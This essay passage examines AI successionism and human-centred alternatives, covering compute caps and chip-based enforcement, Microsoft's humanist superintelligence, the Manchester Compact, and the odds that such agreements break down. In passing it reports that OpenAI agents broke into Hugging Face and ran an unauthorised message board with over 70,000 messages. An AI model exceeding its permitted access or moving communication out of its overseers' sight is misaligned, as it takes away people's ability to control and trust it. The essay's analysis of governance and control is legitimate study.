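Shiller thinks attachment to our own species resembles bias towards our own race or sex. But a racist gives less weight to the interests of people who already exist, whereas people who decline to create a happier being take nothing away from anyone. Shiller can answer that the victims of future climate change don't exist yet either, and we still owe them something. That is fair, but his principle requires only comparatively small sacrifices. People who want children, or who want their language, religion or family to continue, could reasonably say that ending all of these for ever is a very large sacrifice, even if nobody suffers pain.

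It is also a sacrifice that hardly anyone has agreed to. Torres writes that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want machines to take over. Torres cites no survey, and some people plainly do want it, but they are probably a small minority.

Sutton replies that most of humanity has never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. He is right, but a lack of influence is usually a reason to give people more of it. People can also outlive a bad government or overthrow it, which might be impossible under a superintelligence. Successionists could add that no generation consents to the world it is born into, but that applies to later generations, and the people alive now can still refuse.

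Shiller's plan respects consent, since he does not want to bar anyone from having children. It would therefore probably fail to end humanity. If only one person in a hundred declined to take part, about 83 million people would remain, and their descendants could be numerous again within a few centuries. Successionists have to either accept that humanity will probably continue or override the people who refuse.

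According to The Gray Area, a podcast on which Samuel discussed her article, she also criticises successionism for borrowing old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence, and warns that AI is dangerous to worship. The resemblance to religion may help explain why people find the view attractive, but it does not make the view false. Worshipping AI is dangerous because someone who regards a machine as morally superior has less reason to check what it does.

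### Built from scratch or transformed

The writer Émile Torres complains in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that critics of successionism, including Samuel and Olle Häggström in recent articles, focus too narrowly on people who want to build successors from scratch. Many others in the industry reject that idea but hope that people will enhance their bodies, merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres argues that a new kind of being would replace the human species either way. The two camps disagree only about whether this being would be a transformed version of us.

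Sam Altman is one of Torres's examples. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman wrote that people could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. Musk's 2026 post mentions only the bootloader. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. That would rule out successors built from scratch, but it would still allow people to become something else.

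Torres distinguishes creating or becoming posthumans from letting them replace everyone else. Many people accept the first but say they want ordinary humans to live on beside the posthumans. Torres calls this the coexistence view and thinks it is "totally implausible". Torres argues that ordinary humans would have no economic, scientific or political use in a world run by posthumans, but would still use land and energy that the posthumans could put to other purposes. Torres therefore expects ordinary humans to survive only briefly.

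The argument is convincing about power, because enhanced people much more capable than everyone else would probably run the world. Merger for some could therefore mean displacement for the rest. The argument is weaker about extinction, because people often keep things they have no use for. Posthumans who had once been human might also have parents, friends or children who had chosen not to change, which would give them a reason to protect ordinary people that a machine built from scratch might lack. That reason could fade over many generations as those ties grew more distant.

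Torres also calls people "pro-extinctionists" because of this prediction. One of them is Amodei, who has written that uploaded minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, and that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out. Someone who wants enhancement and wrongly expects ordinary people to be safe is mistaken about what will happen, which is different from wanting them gone. But the mistake could do as much harm as the wish, so anyone who hopes for coexistence needs to explain what would protect people who are no longer useful.

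## What a human-centred future is and whether it could last

One way to protect people who are no longer useful is to stop machines from making them useless in the first place. The psychologist and futures scholar Jennifer Gidley recommends something like this in *The Future: A Very Short Introduction* (2017). She contrasts two futures, which she says she deliberately oversimplifies. In the technotopian future, people build machines to outthink them, enhance their own bodies and dream of leaving for Mars. In the human-centred future, they put their effort into education, culture, a fairer division of resources and care for the Earth.

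Gidley adapted the contrast from *Changing Images of Man* (1982), a study by Campbell, Elgin and colleagues that O. W. Markley and Willis Harman edited at the research institute SRI International. The study contrasts a "technological extrapolationist" image of humanity, which continues present industrial trends, with an "evolutionary transformationalist" one, in which society changes its aims and its idea of what people are. The institute's researchers had earlier compared some fifty plausible futures and found only a handful desirable, mainly because of population growth, pollution and dwindling resources. They concluded that reaching any of these would probably require new laws, new ethics and even a new conception of human nature.

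Gidley makes three separate claims: that technology should serve human development, that people who expect a singularity rely on technological determinism, and that machine superintelligence is impossible.

Recent progress in AI has weakened the claim that machines can never match human intelligence. Gidley called "artificial intelligence" an oxymoron, and a sympathetic review by Foresight International quoted the remark with approval. She argued that a machine can never exceed the limits of its inventors' design and programming. She thought even a machine with general intelligence would reach only the formal logic that the psychologist Jean Piaget found in adolescents, far short of the imagination and intuition of mature adults. But developers now train AI systems on data instead of programming them step by step, and the systems acquire abilities that nobody wrote into them. Some have solved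 mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

She also suggested that AI might be about to enter another "winter", a period of disappointment like those that followed earlier booms. Nine years later, that has not happened. Investors could still lose confidence, but the models that companies have already trained would still work.

Events have refuted Gidley's main reasons for claiming that nobody can build a superintelligence, though not the claim itself, since nobody has built one. She can still say that intelligence is by nature not artificial, but a machine that planned wars better than any general would be just as dangerous if we called its talent "capability", the word she prefers.

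Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues make a similar mistake in *Human augmentation, not replacement* (2022). They call the singularity a myth and argue that machines can never fully replace people, because people will always define what the machines are for. But people had defined the purpose of OpenAI's agents, and the agents still broke into Hugging Face. The paper's practical complaint still holds, which is that researchers who concentrate on replacing workers give less attention to whether a machine leaves its user with more or less say over the work.

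Gidley's view of what technology is for does not depend on her mistake either. It matters more if superintelligence is possible, because only then could such a machine threaten people. Her charge of determinism concerns how people reason, and it is about half right. It fits Sutton, as well as Barnett and colleagues, but not Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop, or Chalmers, whose argument allows for deliberate prevention.

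Gidley's programme is mostly about education and inner development. It leaves open how capable people should let machines become, and writers who share her aim disagree about that.

### Machines that assist workers

The most modest version of the position concerns how people design and use AI at work. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to a scale of automation that engineers have used since 1978. The scale runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person, so every gain in automation seems to require a loss of human control. Shneiderman replaces it with two scales, one for automation and one for human control, and says designers should usually aim high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but lets the surgeon cut more precisely.

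Designers can automate too much or leave people too much control. Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic system that its designers believed could not fail. They left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, as when a train driver can take a bend at any speed. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, treats over-automation and over-control as distinct failures with different risks. Shneiderman's remedies come largely from aviation: records like those of a flight recorder, reports of near misses, and oversight by outside regulators, auditors and insurers.

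He grants that airbags and pacemakers have to act without asking anyone because there is no time. He also expects computers to take more control wherever conditions become standard, as in a lift shaft. Both exceptions cover more cases as AI improves. If one person supervises a hundred agents that work faster than anyone can read, a designer could still describe human control as high, but the supervisor would mostly be approving work they had not read.

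Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, ask how such machines would affect the value of human skill. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do. Two of the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance differ in this respect. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide anyone, trained or not, through a repair. The other takes a trained mechanic's photographs and readings, suggests tests and completes the paperwork. A person still does the repair with either tool, but only the second gives people a reason to train as mechanics.

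The three economists think such help is often more practical than automation, because a machine that works alone has to be almost flawless, while a stethoscope is useful even though it sometimes misleads a doctor. This is a good argument about unreliable AI, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. They also doubt that machines will soon outdo people at everything. That assumption was already debatable in February 2026 and is riskier now.

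They also explain why companies might automate even when it is inefficient. Suppose a firm earns $100, of which $40 goes to skilled workers and $60 to shareholders. A machine that lets the firm hire cheaper workers cuts earnings to $90 and wages to $20. The firm produces less, but its shareholders now get $70.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine kinds of policy against this, including equal taxes on hiring people and buying software, and legal protection for workers whose expertise trains a machine. Their strongest suggestion is to start with health care and education, where governments already pay much of the bill. Public insurance covers 43% of American health spending. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to encourage electronic records, the share of American hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade.

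The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, replies that after reading the paper he still does not know what pro-worker AI is. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that a technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of business decisions, which no plan from Washington can neatly direct. The hospital records show that a government can make an industry adopt a technology quickly, but they don't show that it can predict the effect on employment. Even the helpful tool for mechanics might eliminate jobs. If it doubled what each mechanic could do, and airlines wanted only 50% more maintenance, they would need a quarter fewer mechanics.

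### Tools with a limit on their power

Building a tool that helps mechanics does not stop another company from building a superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should forbid superintelligence. He classifies AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one job. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was highly intelligent but only at Go. A system with all three properties, at or above the level of the most able people, could replace people wholesale, and he thinks nobody should build one unless they can guarantee control of it. He calls the rest "Tool AI" and thinks it could supply almost everything people want from the technology. Tool AI can still be dangerous, but he compares it to a chainsaw and a system with all three properties to a pet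 tiger.

Under his plan, governments would cap the computing that goes into any AI system at 10²⁷ operations, and the rate at which it runs at 10²⁰ operations a second. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. They would also need a licence, which at the top level would require them to demonstrate safety before they started building.

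Enforcement would rely on the chips. One company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another manufactures the vast majority of those chips. Makers could build in locks that let a chip work only with permission or only in certain places. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a message within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

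The cap would soon become less effective as AI training became more efficient. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what used to take almost a hundred times as many (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). If training efficiency doubles every four and a half months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the same gain would take two and a half years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and Aguirre accepts that limiting computing might eventually stop being useful.

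His plan would have been easier to carry out when he proposed it in March 2025. No AI system had then used 10²⁷ operations, the cap he suggested. Training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the same cap might now require companies to withdraw models they already sell. He also concedes that a system that is both general and highly capable may be easy to make autonomous, and companies have since done this commercially.

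### Superintelligence under human control

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants superintelligence that stays under human control. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes AI that far exceeds people at particular problems but has only limited freedom to act alone. His best example is medicine. He reports that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 85% of the puzzling cases that a leading medical journal publishes for its readers to solve, while human doctors got about 20% right at most.

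Aguirre would also count a system that is superhuman only at diagnosis as a tool. Such a system is not a superintelligence in the usual sense, so Suleyman's example is narrower than his term implies. If Microsoft did build a general superintelligence, the company would have to contain something that never stopped improving, and Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring explanation of how to do that. Yet he also says that humanist superintelligence will always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". He cannot promise that about a general system while the containment problem remains unsolved.

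Aguirre thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's rules might require everyone to do what the fern wanted, but the company would act too fast and in too many ways for the rules to mean anything. He relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, the principle from control theory that, roughly, a controller needs as many possible responses as the system has ways of behaving.

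The principle applies to control over every detail. Airline passengers who cannot fly the plane can still tell whether it has landed in the right city. People might control a superintelligence in this looser sense wherever they can check a result and undo it. That is more plausible for a single diagnosis than for redesigning an economy.

Suleyman's version would require companies to give up some capability, and Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft had accepted this. The company published a Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, and Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* quotes Suleyman's promise to "happily trade some autonomy for control". According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, an Italian report, the code provides for independent checks and for thresholds based on training compute.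 Under the code, people should also be able to read whatever AI models send one another. This rule addresses a real danger, since the OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through their unauthorised message board.

Suleyman also wants machines to have no goals or property of their own. He says in Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’* that people should not create a "silicon species" that competes with them for resources. He thinks that training a model to believe it may have rights could make it harder to shut down, though he calls this a hypothesis that researchers still need to test. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports his most recent rule, that companies should not build what they cannot align. However, Microsoft wrote its own rules and can change them.

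### Elected governments and the Manchester Compact

Others want governments to decide how fast AI develops and what it is for. In June 2026 the British prime minister at the time asked whether "we shape this change" or let it shape us (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, 2026). His successor, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, telling a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI.

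Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
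4. AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

Governments could write the middle two guardrails into law now, but the first requires a result that engineers do not know how to guarantee. Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's finding that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If they are not, developers would have to stop to comply with the first guardrail, but Burnham has not said that it requires this.

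The compact is also a year away. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait that long, and the institute will publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The largest obstacle is the US government. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

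Few rules for keeping AI human-centred are legally binding so far. The G20 adopted principles for "human-centred" AI in 2019, but they are voluntary, like the safety accord that six companies signed with Trump. At the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact that would always keep humans responsible for decisions (*Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*, The Telegraph India). The European Union's AI Act is legally binding and bans some uses of AI, but Aguirre points out that it exempts military systems, is hard to enforce against American companies, and does not stop anyone from developing a superintelligence.

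### Rivals who drop the arrangement

A human-centred arrangement has to hold every year, but a rival who builds a superintelligence needs to succeed only once. Suppose the chance of such a breach is 2% a year. The chance that the arrangement lasts 50 years is then

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

With a yearly chance of 0.1%, it is about 95%. The real risk would change over time, rising as chips and software improved and falling if inspectors got better at their work or someone learned to align a superintelligence. The example still shows that an agreement could look secure in any given year and probably fail within a lifetime.

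How much a rival gains by abandoning a human-centred approach depends on what the others have given up. If trained mechanics with good tools would do better than their replacements, a company that replaces its mechanics gains nothing in the market, even if its shareholders take a larger share of its income. A country that builds a general, autonomous superintelligence while everyone else keeps to tools might gain a decisive military advantage, if it could control the system. The versions that offer the most protection against replacement are therefore the most tempting to abandon. Suleyman concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, which would put developers of safer systems in the position of the cautious developer in the race table.

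Even a lasting arrangement might not leave people in charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He did not want a benevolent machine to rule humanity for ever, but he saw no other future once superintelligence exists, and he preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her impression that such views are common there is weak evidence, but her main point does not depend on it. In the hopeful plans she describes, people live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer choose, and nobody explains what democracy would mean there or when most of humanity agreed to this future.

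It is fair to apply this test to the human-centred plans too, and "human control" does not automatically pass it. A superintelligence that obeyed one company or one president would be under human control, but almost everyone else would have no control over it. Aguirre counts this concentration of power among his reasons for not building one. But he too leaves open a later handover, if humanity chooses it after long study and a worldwide discussion. That would meet Teslo's demand for consent from the people alive at the time, but their grandchildren would have to live with the decision and might have no way to reverse it.

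### Agreements, defences and voters

One answer to the problem of rivals comes from Aguirre, who thinks China and the United States could each give up superintelligence out of self-interest, because a government that lost control of a superintelligence would lose control of its own country. An agreement would then only have to assure each that the other was not cheating. The final chapter of *Keep the Future Human* says this takes international cooperation, "but less than one might think". His reasoning is sound if both governments believe in the danger. But Aguirre admits that the world has a poor record of preventing great powers from developing something they badly want, and Trump's statement suggests that at least the United States still wants superintelligence.

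Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, is more hopeful. His group read 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on governing AI never used the language of competition, race or rivalry. The documents remained cooperative through a pandemic and a war. But diplomats write such documents so that every member can sign them, and the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips during the same period. The findings suggest that governments can keep talking about AI while they compete over it, which would help them negotiate a treaty but is little evidence that they would comply with it.

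Defensive technology could make a breach less damaging. Aguirre suggests using AI tools to write software that is mathematically proven to have certain properties, such as always allowing a person to shut it down. Engineers can now do this only for fairly short programs and simple properties, but AI that is good at proofs should let them handle longer programs and more complex properties. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help in testing models. At present, though, attackers seem to be gaining. Burnham told the committee that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and that one attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

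Better defences would still help against criminals and weaker AI systems that escape control. They would probably not be enough against a rival's superintelligence if the defenders had limited themselves to slower and less capable tools. The defenders would then need to find the rival's data centre before training finished, so defence would again depend on inspection.

Public demand is a third source of support, and much of it already exists. In a 2024 survey cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, 52% of American workers were worried about what AI would do to their jobs. Using AI at work does not seem to reassure them, since 42% of those who used it expected it to reduce their future opportunities, compared with 30% of those who did not. Aguirre says that large majorities want slower and more careful development, and Burnham calls the growth of public concern since he took office in July "unbelievable".

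As customers, though, the same people buy the most capable assistant they can get, so a company that sold a more limited one could lose them. Voters can avoid this problem by setting one rule for all companies, at least within their own country. But their influence may not last. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments listen to people partly because they need them, the public can demand a human-centred future more effectively now than after machines have taken over most jobs.
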